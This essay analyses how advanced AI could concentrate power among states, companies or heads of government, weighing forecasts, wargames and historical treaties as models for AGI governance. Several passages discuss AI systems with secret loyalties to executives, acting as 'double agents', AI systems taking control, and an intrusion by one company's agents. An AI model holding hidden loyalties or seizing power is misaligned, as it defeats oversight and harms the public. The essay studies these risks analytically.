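The last column applies the three futures from the start of this subject to RAND's stories. Only The Corked Bottle leaves the ranking nearly unchanged, and even there countries could rise or fall depending on how well they used the AI they already had. In The New '90s, the United States stays in first place and widens its lead, which could make other countries less willing to follow rules that Washington had written.

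The two dimensions also allow other combinations. A centralised Chinese programme could reach AGI first, for example, or the United States could gain from competition among many American companies. So centralisation alone doesn't determine which country benefits.

Writers choose scenarios to cover different possibilities and could easily split one into two, so if five of eight scenarios favoured one country, that wouldn't give it a five-in-eight chance of coming out ahead. A ranking of states also leaves out how power is divided within each state. A centralised American programme could keep the United States ahead of China while moving a great deal of power from Congress to the president, and a law that relied on Congress would then fail.

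### An estimate of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

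If a reader thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that alignment would then have a 60% chance of being solved, the 23% conditional estimate gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11%, for this outcome. That figure leaves out futures in which AI systems themselves take control, which would also end the power of everyone who holds it today.

More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus gives them less weight mainly because the company's own government can notice the company gaining power and intervene.

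Events in 2026 suggest that the US government is better at intervening in AI companies than at noticing problems. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models within a day, but it needed outside researchers to discover the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The government might find it even harder to notice a company gaining power through a model it used only internally.

Earlier work at Forethought suggests what officials would need to look for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three risk factors:

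- AI workers that are loyal only to an institution's leaders
- AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect
- exclusive access for a few people to abilities that would help them seize power

A president could openly demand loyal AI systems for the army, as presidents already appoint loyal officials. A company's chief executive would more likely need to hide what it was doing. This fits the view that heads of government pose a greater danger than company executives, since they start with more legal authority and have fewer people above them who could intervene.

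Control could also pass to a few people without a coup. Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a gradual route in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters would keep de jure power, as in the captured democracies that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

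### How a model and gut feeling combine

The estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* combine nonplus's overall gut feeling with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The overall estimates have wide ranges.

Suppose a company leader can take control only by gaining a large lead, hiding it from the government, making the company's AI systems personally loyal, and defeating any attempt to intervene. If each step has a 50% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a forecaster's intuitive estimate for the whole route is 12%, averaging the two gives about 9%.

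| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 13.0% |

Few people can tell whether an unprecedented event has a 50% or a 60% chance, yet using 60% instead of 50% for each of the four steps roughly doubles the estimated chance that all four happen. The steps probably also affect one another, since a company with far better AI than anyone else would find it easier to hide its lead and resist intervention. If gaining the lead has a 50% chance, and each of the three later steps then has an 80% chance, the total rises to about 26%.

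Breaking a forecast into steps is still useful. It shows which step two people disagree about, and it can stop a forecaster from giving a high probability to a vivid story that requires many things to happen. But a model adds no new evidence if all its inputs come from the same person's judgement.

Another writer on the forum LessWrong gives a much higher estimate in *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, putting the chance that the current course leads to stable autocracy by default at more than 50%. The argument is that AI will displace workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. A simulation based on current data suggests that the time to intervene ends around 2027. However, the simulation depends on how quickly a legislature would act in a crisis it has never faced, which present-day data can't settle.

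The two estimates also concern different events, so both forecasters could be right. An autocracy that gave real influence to several thousand party officials and generals would count towards the 50% but not towards the 23%.

### When people play out a crisis

Simulation exercises rely on the choices of a group rather than one writer's story. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players face an acute crisis as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. They discuss options and recommend a response. Rich Girven reports that RAND ran 52 of these two-hour games in a year, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations.

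*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players' responses depended on how much time they thought they had and on whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those beliefs also matter in the theory of preventive war, but in this exercise they differed even among players who had the same briefing. A government's reaction to a rival's AI programme may therefore be hard to predict even for someone who knows all the facts the government has.

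Some conclusions rest on very few games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of another crisis. If all four groups had made the same choice, that would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a choice that only 47% of such groups would make has about a 5% chance of being made by all four.

The format also builds in the assumption of stable power, since the players are the president's senior advisers. The exercises can show what such officials might recommend, but they are poorly suited to showing whether companies would obey, whether Congress would matter, or whether the executive would still be in charge.

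In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, separate teams represent states and companies, and the balance of power between them can shift as they play. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, among them former officials and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to entrench its lead. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips, on which the American lead depended.

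One game can't show how often this would happen. The players chose the export ban, but the moderator decided how it affected the odds of war, so the result partly reflects the moderator's theory of Chinese behaviour. The game is better evidence that experienced people may choose a drastic policy quickly than that the policy would cause an invasion.

### Dates and speeds

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2027 for superintelligence when he published the scenario *AI 2027*. When Luisa Rodriguez later interviewed him, his median was 2029, and he gave a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress. In November 2026, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened its forecasts sharply. All the forecasts in the update now have AI able to replace the best human AI researchers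 likely arriving in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone would come before superintelligence, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

When AGI arrives affects which states are likely to gain power. The United States will almost certainly still have far more computing power than China if AGI arrives in 2027, but by the late 2030s China will have had a decade to build its own chip industry. An early date also leaves less time to correct rules. For example, the deadline for the full review of the EU's AI Act falls about two years after the AI Futures Project expects the milestone to be reached.

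How fast AI improves once it can do AI research matters more for the balance of power between companies. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top American developers have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Suppose one company is three months ahead when AI starts to make research ten times faster. It would make thirty months of progress, measured at today's pace, before its closest rival got the same speedup.

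Cotra thinks such a company might get so far ahead that police forces and armies would have to rely on its AI for protection against AI systems, including the company's own. If it had trained its systems to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on something like double agents. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

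This conflicts with nonplus's view that governments can usually stop companies, but part of the disagreement is about speed. If a government needed two months to investigate a company, the company would make two months of progress in that time at today's pace, or the equivalent of twenty months in the faster case. Someone could agree with nonplus about the power of governments and still side with Cotra if they expected progress to be that fast.

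A plateau in AI progress would remove much of this danger. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications, with models in 2026 still struggling with basic reasoning tasks. Real models have turned out much stronger, so a plateau that began now would leave whoever already had AI with more capable systems than in the scenario.

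### Disagreements that faster or slower AI would not settle

In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch wrote that partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then control model releases and decide whose values the models followed. Linch can accept Cotra's view of how fast AI will progress and still disagree about who would control the leading company by then.

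A similar disagreement concerns dictators. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) starts from the old problem that capable generals and officials are best placed to overthrow a ruler. Dictators therefore often appoint loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI could monitor officials without relying on informants who have their own interests, for instance by flagging a change in someone's spending, or could replace the officials altogether.

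Gunitsky doubts how well this would work. A ruler who replaced the secret police with software would still need people to maintain, update and secure it, and those people could gain the kind of power that generals hold now. If they did, the autocratic route in Forethought's estimate would be less likely to leave only a handful of people in control, however capable the AI became.

Experts also disagree about whether the speed of AGI development is itself dangerous. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rival powers more stable. Many others fear that a race will make them less stable. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to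 prepare for advanced AI. Such an architecture would be useful in a fast race, but governments would have less time to build it.

| Forecast | Who gains | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Most often a head of government | Officials repeatedly failing to notice or restrain a powerful company |
| Cotra, if progress is fast | The leading AI company | AI doing much of AI research while rivals stay close in capability |
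| Gunitsky, if AI can replace officials | Autocrats, at the expense of their subordinates | Rulers becoming equally dependent on the engineers who run the AI |

According to most of the forecasts, a few people could gain a great deal of power. The forecasts differ on whether those people would work in a company, a democratic government or an autocracy, and therefore on which institution should restrain them.

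### Making rules without a favourite forecast

*AI National Security Scenarios*, the 2025 report of a workshop by the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI within five years and the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. This is sensible advice, but a government can't prepare equally for everything, and a rule that works under many distributions of power may work less well under the present one than a rule designed for it.

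Invented scores out of ten show how a lawmaker could weigh this cost.

| | Persistence | Entrenchment | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule built around today's leaders | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Rule that works whoever leads | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If the three futures are equally likely, the rule built around today's leaders scores 5 on average and the more adaptable one about 6.3. If entrenchment and redistribution remain as likely as each other, the lawmaker should prefer the first rule only when persistence is more than about 54% likely. The 23% estimate doesn't establish that persistence is this likely, because the remaining 77% includes futures in which a few hundred people hold power, or in which China overtakes the United States without becoming a tiny dictatorship.

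Lawmakers can sometimes act without settling the probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting on "no regrets" actions against AI risks, attended by two members of Congress. The participants broadly agreed that the risks could be significant, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. They also thought that the risks grow as systems become more capable and don't depend on a single milestone. A rule that took effect only when someone declared that AGI had arrived would therefore come too late for some of them.

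A rough estimate can justify a cheap safeguard. Suppose a permanent takeover by a company would do 1,000 units of harm, and independent inspections would cut its probability by an eighth. If the chance of a takeover is 8%, the inspections prevent an expected 10 units of harm. If the chance is 2%, they prevent 2.5. A lawmaker who believes the 8% figure and one who believes the 2% figure should both support inspections that cost one unit, but only the first should support inspections that cost five.

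The choice is harder when a safeguard against one group gives power to another. Forethought considers company takeovers less likely because governments can stop companies, but most of the total risk in its estimate involves heads of government. A law that let a president halt any training run could reduce the danger from companies but make it easier for the president to force one into a partnership. If a halt order expired after 30 days unless a court approved it, the president could still act quickly against a dangerous company but would find it harder to control one by threatening a permanent shutdown.

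## How treaties and organisations fared when power moved

Older institutions provide real examples of the choice between a rigid rule and an adaptable one. The Washington Naval Treaty fixed each navy's share of battleships. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) used a cut-off date to decide which countries counted as nuclear powers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave its members quotas that they review every few years, and the satellite organisation Intelsat tied members' votes to how much they used its system. Only the NPT and the IMF still exist in roughly their original form.

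### Fixed shares of battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit them. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so Japan could have nine ships of that size and the United States fifteen.

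The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty provided for changes in circumstances. Any party that thought a change had affected its naval security could call a conference, and the United States had to organise one after eight years to consider new technology. But the parties could change their tonnage shares only by mutual agreement, so any country could refuse to give up part of its share.

The treaty capped the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and navies responded by building many close to the 10,000-ton limit. In 1930 the five powers agreed in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* to start no replacement battleships before 1937. That treaty also limited the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies.

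On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the 1922 treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. The US Secretary of State, Hull (1934), replied the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, arguing that countries should have equal security rather than equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed.

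Notice from one country, Japan, was enough to end the treaty for all five. The formal letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), set the end date as 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan.

The evidence that Japan outgrew its share under the treaty is mixed. Japan had built nearly up to its limits while the United States had not, so its navy was relatively stronger in 1934 than the ratio implied. But American industry could still have outbuilt Japan's by far more than five to three. Japan's aims had changed at least as much as its power, especially after it occupied Manchuria in 1931. A more flexible ratio might have kept Japan in the treaty for longer, but any formula that tracked industrial capacity would have given it a smaller share.

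### A cut-off date for nuclear powers

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), divides countries into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that every party will negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

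India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state excludes all four. India could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

An amendment to the treaty needs support from a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member of the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections. The parties have never amended it. Their one scheduled chance to let it lapse came in 1995, at a conference the treaty required after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. They extended it indefinitely.

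Countries without nuclear weapons had some bargaining power before that vote, which they used to obtain further promises, including work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. They can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The parties still hold regular review conferences, but failed to agree on a final document in 2015, 2022 and 2026. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each failure to a single regional dispute, most recently over Iran. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

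The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of weapons programmes explain part of this. The treaty's fixed cut-off date for official recognition as a nuclear-weapon state probably helped too, because governments couldn't gain that status by testing a bomb later.

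The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for recognising nuclear-weapon states could last because the treaty did not need the five nuclear powers to be equally strong or to stay as strong as they were. Britain's relative decline and China's rise did not change other members' obligations. The treaty depended much more on most countries continuing to see an advantage in staying without nuclear weapons.

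### IMF quotas

The IMF lends to countries that can't pay for their imports or service their foreign debts. Each member has a quota, which determines most of its votes, how much it pays in and how much it can normally borrow. The members must review all quotas at least every five years, so in principle the shares can follow changes in the world economy.

When the IMF began, the United States held about a third of the votes. As its share fell, members raised the majority needed to change quotas from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto. The United States now has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can still block a change in quotas that every other member supports.

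China has about 6% of the votes in the IMF, although it produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates. The IMF's quota formula, which includes trade and reserves as well as output, would give China about twice its current quota share. In 2010 the members agreed to move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging economies. The US Congress approved the change only in December 2015, and it took effect the following month. In 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which would increase the IMF's resources but leave each member's share the same.

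The review clause guarantees only a discussion. A member that expects to lose from a review can withhold its votes, and the old shares stay in force. A regulator faces the same problem when its powers can't change without the consent of the company it regulates, although here the veto holder is losing relative power rather than gaining it.

Rising countries have partly worked around the IMF. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up a $100 billion reserve pool to help one another in a currency crisis. But a member that wants more than 30% of its maximum must also have an IMF programme, so the pool still relies on the IMF, even though the five countries dislike how votes there are shared. China also founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26% of the votes. Major decisions need 75%, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

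### Intelsat

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), his government wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. The government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with foreign partners.

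Comsat raised $200 million from investors, and European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The United States could have gone ahead alone, but a global system needed ground stations abroad and radio frequencies that other countries had to agree to reserve. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that created Intelsat and made Comsat its manager.

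Each member's votes matched its share of the investment. Negotiators set the shares using estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Forethought gives the US share as 60.1%. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0%, and the members' shares add up to 100% only with that figure.

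Later members could take at most 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. New members could therefore reduce the American share only to:

61 × 0.83 = 50.6%

This is close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. The interim rule based shares on a single estimate of use and then largely fixed them, so a member's share did not fall when its use fell.

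Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could win those votes alone, provided that other members with at least 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as choosing the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which at the start meant 73.5%. The United States, Britain and Canada together had 73.15%, so they needed another partner.

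If the committee could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

### The duty to renegotiate

The other founders accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required the committee to report by 1 January 1969 with recommendations for permanent arrangements, and the United States to call a conference within three months of receiving the report. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to influence general policy.

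In the Intelsat negotiations, the United States and European governments both expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The European governments wanted to settle the permanent terms later, when they would have a stronger bargaining position. American negotiators wanted to control the first few years, when members would choose the type of satellite. AT&T was developing satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat instead chose geostationary satellites, as the United States wanted. These stay above one point on the equator and suit poorer countries better. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

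The United States opened the conference on time, in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the following year, and the delegates agreed a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. The interim terms stayed in force until then, which favoured the United States but also kept the satellites operating while governments argued.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) made three important changes:

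- Each member's investment share now followed its actual use of the satellites, and its votes on the board followed the part of that use that came from international and similar services.
- No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally.
- A major decision needed at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members regardless of their votes.

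The last rule took away the guaranteed American veto. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of 20, any 17 members could outvote it, so it needed at least three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal. Management also passed from Comsat to Intelsat, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

### One decline under three voting rules

Suppose an organisation's leading member accounts for 60% of its use, and this later falls to 30%. The table compares a fixed share with two rules that follow use, one with a floor of 50.5% and one with a cap of 40%. The last column shows what would happen if the leader's use rose to 80% instead.

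| Rule | Votes at 60% use | Votes at 30% use | Votes at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Use, with a floor of 50.5% | 60% | 50.5% | 80% |
| Use, with a cap of 40% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Under the fixed share, the declining leader has two votes for each point of use (60 ÷ 30), while the others have about 0.57 (40 ÷ 70). The floor narrows this gap, but the leader can still win a simple-majority vote alone with 50.5%. Under the cap, it needs allies from the start. The leader can block a decision that needs two-thirds of the votes alone if it has 40%, but not if it has 30%.

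The last column shows the opposite case, in which the leader becomes stronger. A floor does nothing to restrain the leader, while the cap prevents it from taking control. But members invested in Intelsat in proportion to their use, so a member with 80% of the use would have paid roughly 80% of the capital costs for 40% of the votes, and would have had a strong reason to build its own system. A cap therefore works well against entrenchment only while the leader would lose more by leaving than by sharing control.

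Use can also be a poor measure of power. If the leader moved half its calls from satellites to its own undersea cables, its share of Intelsat's use would fall and it would lose votes. Yet its bargaining position would be stronger, because it would depend less on the organisation.

Intelsat's voting rule adjusted to changes among its members but could not make them keep using its satellites, and they moved traffic elsewhere. The organisation faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to charge every user the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries that had few alternatives. After the Cold War, the United States had much less political interest in keeping the system going, and in 2001 the members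 privatised it.

### Why a leading state might bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might accept limits on its own power. He studied settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won has an unusually large advantage, but it knows that the advantage will shrink. It can force others to obey, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Weaker states accept the institutions because they fear that the leading state will otherwise dominate or abandon them. The leading state hopes that the institutions will keep serving its interests after it declines.

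An example with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a leader that refuses any limits has 60 units of influence now and 30 a generation later. If it builds an institution, it has 50 now and 45 later. If δ is the weight it gives to the later period, it prefers the institution when:

50 + 45δ > 60 + 30δ

This holds when δ is above two-thirds. A government that thinks mostly about the next few years would refuse, while one that cares almost as much about the next generation as about the present one would accept.

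The IMF fits this argument well. The United States has lost half its original share of the votes, but it still has a veto 80 years later. Intelsat fits less well, because the United States accepted less control later in exchange for more at the start. It cared more about the early choice of satellite than about later decisions. If the first decisions about a technology are the hardest to reverse, a leading state may reasonably prefer early control to lasting influence.

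Sceptics reply that institutions can't restrain a state that is strong enough to need restraining. A dominant state can break the rules, and a rising one can leave, as Japan did. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's and Powell's models, and signing a treaty doesn't remove it. Ikenberry answers that a state loses more by leaving as time passes, because governments and companies build their plans around an institution. That is plausible for the IMF, whose lending many countries rely on. It was much less true of the naval treaty, which gave Japan no service it would lose by leaving.

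### When a treaty has no clause for the change

International law offers a country a last resort if power shifts in a way that a treaty doesn't provide for. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a party withdraw from a treaty or end it because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A country can't use the article to leave or end a treaty that sets a boundary, or if it caused the change by breaching an international obligation to another party.

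Courts apply these conditions narrowly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part and argued that the fall of communism, the project's poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997. It found that political conditions were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, and that the other changes did not radically transform what Hungary still had to do.

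A country that merely loses relative power would therefore have a weak case. Suppose a state accepts 10% of the votes in an organisation when it produces 10% of the members' combined output, and its share of output later grows to 30%. The bargain is now much worse for it, but its duties may not have changed. Article 62 also allows only withdrawal, termination or suspension, so it can't give the state more votes.

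The requirement that the change be unforeseen is a particular problem for agreements on AI. Finke thinks a country outside an agreement to limit AI might trigger Article 62 by gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But negotiators who had discussed that possibility could hardly say later that they hadn't foreseen it. Article 62 would probably not help them, so they would need to write into the agreement what should happen in that case.

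### Features that predict survival

Four cases are too few to show which designs usually last, but researchers have studied much larger groups. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined national constitutions from 1789 to 2005 and estimated that half last less than 19 years. If the risk were the same every year, about 3.6% of the constitutions still in force would end each year.

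Wars, coups and other crises ended many constitutions, but design also made a difference. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups helped write and maintain them, if politicians could amend them fairly easily, and if they were more detailed. Easier amendment lets a country correct a constitution instead of replacing it. Detail may help because groups that bargain over specific terms have more invested in the result and fewer later disputes about what they agreed. Some of the association may have another cause, since countries whose politicians can agree on amendments may be more stable anyway.

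International organisations are also less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist by 2015. Young organisations were at greater risk, while those with many members tended to last longer. One likely reason is that losing a member does less damage to an organisation of 150 than to an organisation of five.

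In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos argues that states limit an agreement's length when they are unsure how it will divide the benefits. They can set a trial period and then decide on permanent terms if they expect experience to settle the question, but they need to renegotiate repeatedly if new shocks will keep changing the division. She uses the NPT as an example of the first case. West Germany and Italy worried in the 1960s about how the treaty would affect them, and after 25 years of experience the parties made it permanent.

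Intelsat's founders also planned a single renegotiation, which suits a technology whose leader has one large, temporary advantage. A single renegotiation would suit AI only if power remained stable after the first change, but the lead among AI developers has already moved several times.

Notice periods for leaving vary widely. Finke reports that four months falls at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed, so most agreements require longer. The NPT requires only three months, while the naval treaty required two years. Long notice gives the other parties time to negotiate or prepare, but Japan still left the naval treaty.

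| Institution | How shares or status could change | If one member left | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | All parties had to agree | The treaty ended for everyone | Ended in 1936 |
| NPT | A majority, including all five recognised nuclear powers | It continues for the others | In force and never amended |
| IMF | 85% of the votes | It continues for the others | Active, with shares that lag behind the economy |
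| Intelsat from 1973 | Votes followed use automatically, up to 40% | It continued for the others | Privatised in 2001 |

The cases match the statistics on membership, because the naval treaty had only five members and ended first. They give less support to flexibility, because Intelsat had the voting rule that adjusted most easily, yet the IMF and the NPT have outlasted it. Flexible voting can prevent a fight over control of an institution, but members also need a continuing reason to belong.

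### Survival and success

An institution can last because nobody cares enough to close it. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War to keep the peace. It failed to prevent the Second World War, but it did not formally dissolve until April 1946. A study that looked only at its lifespan would have counted it as surviving throughout the war.

Julia Gray tried to measure this problem in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) by looking for signs that international economic organisations were still doing their jobs. About half were, and roughly 10% were effectively dead. The remaining 38% or so were what she calls zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. If a similar share of other organisations were zombies, survival rates alone would greatly overstate how well international institutions cope with change.

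An institution can also succeed before it ends. The naval treaty lasted 13 years from ratification, and in that time its members scrapped many battleships and built very few. Intelsat delivered global coverage within five years and kept a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. By the time it was privatised, many customers had cheaper ways to make a call, so its privatisation was not clearly a failure, even though it looks like one in a table of lifespans.

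A better test is whether an institution still gets members to do things they would otherwise avoid. The NPT meets this test when a country able to build a bomb admits inspectors, even if the treaty's review conferences fail, and the IMF meets it when a government accepts unpopular conditions in return for a loan. China's long campaign for a larger quota is further evidence that the IMF still matters, because a rising power has little reason to spend years seeking votes in an organisation it could ignore.

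## How proposed AI institutions handle a change in power

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published one of the most detailed proposals for governing AGI at Forethought, an "Intelsat for AGI" in which a group of mostly democratic countries would build AGI together and ban frontier training outside the project. He expects many of the details to be wrong and includes them to give others something concrete to criticise. Other proposals rely on company law, tamper-resistant chips, threats of sabotage, temporary treaties or the ordinary courts. Each design depends on some actor that might become much weaker or much stronger.

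### An American majority in the AGI project

The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would get 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies, but companies would get no votes.

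With 52%, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States would need a further 14.7 percentage points:

66.7 − 52 = 14.7

The other eight founders have 15 points, so all nine together would have 67%, just enough to pass a decision. If the eight held equal shares of about 1.9 points and one refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and the United States would have to find votes elsewhere. The United States could also block any major decision on its own, because everyone else together has only 48%.

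These sums assume that every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would vote, and the American share of the votes would be:

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States could then make major decisions without any other country. It could also do so in the early years, before the organisation had sold the 23%, unless unsold shares counted towards the total. As a second safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. His draft treaty leaves this condition out, so diplomats who started from the draft could give the United States much more power than he intends.

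MacAskill defends the American majority as feasible. He thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AGI without any partners, and he accepts that his plan would let the country entrench its lead. The other founders would get some physical protection in return, with half of the project's data centres outside the United States and access to kill switches for the leaders of every founding country. The project would also split each model's encrypted weights among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

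The main problem is that this protection may weaken after AGI arrives, when the other founders need it most. Today the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips. A United States with AGI might no longer need those machines, and it would already have half of the project's computers on its territory.

The interim terms would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. If it arrived in 2029, the permanent terms would be due by 2034, after the United States had led an AGI programme for five years. The other founders could become weaker while they waited, whereas the Europeans in Intelsat expected to become stronger. The plan would also work badly if the United States declined before AGI, because the 52% would stay fixed and the United States could veto any amendment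 to reduce it.

### Company law as the safeguard

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate safety as it does now and promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom regards the present system as an imperfect version of this model, so his proposal requires fewer new institutions than MacAskill's.

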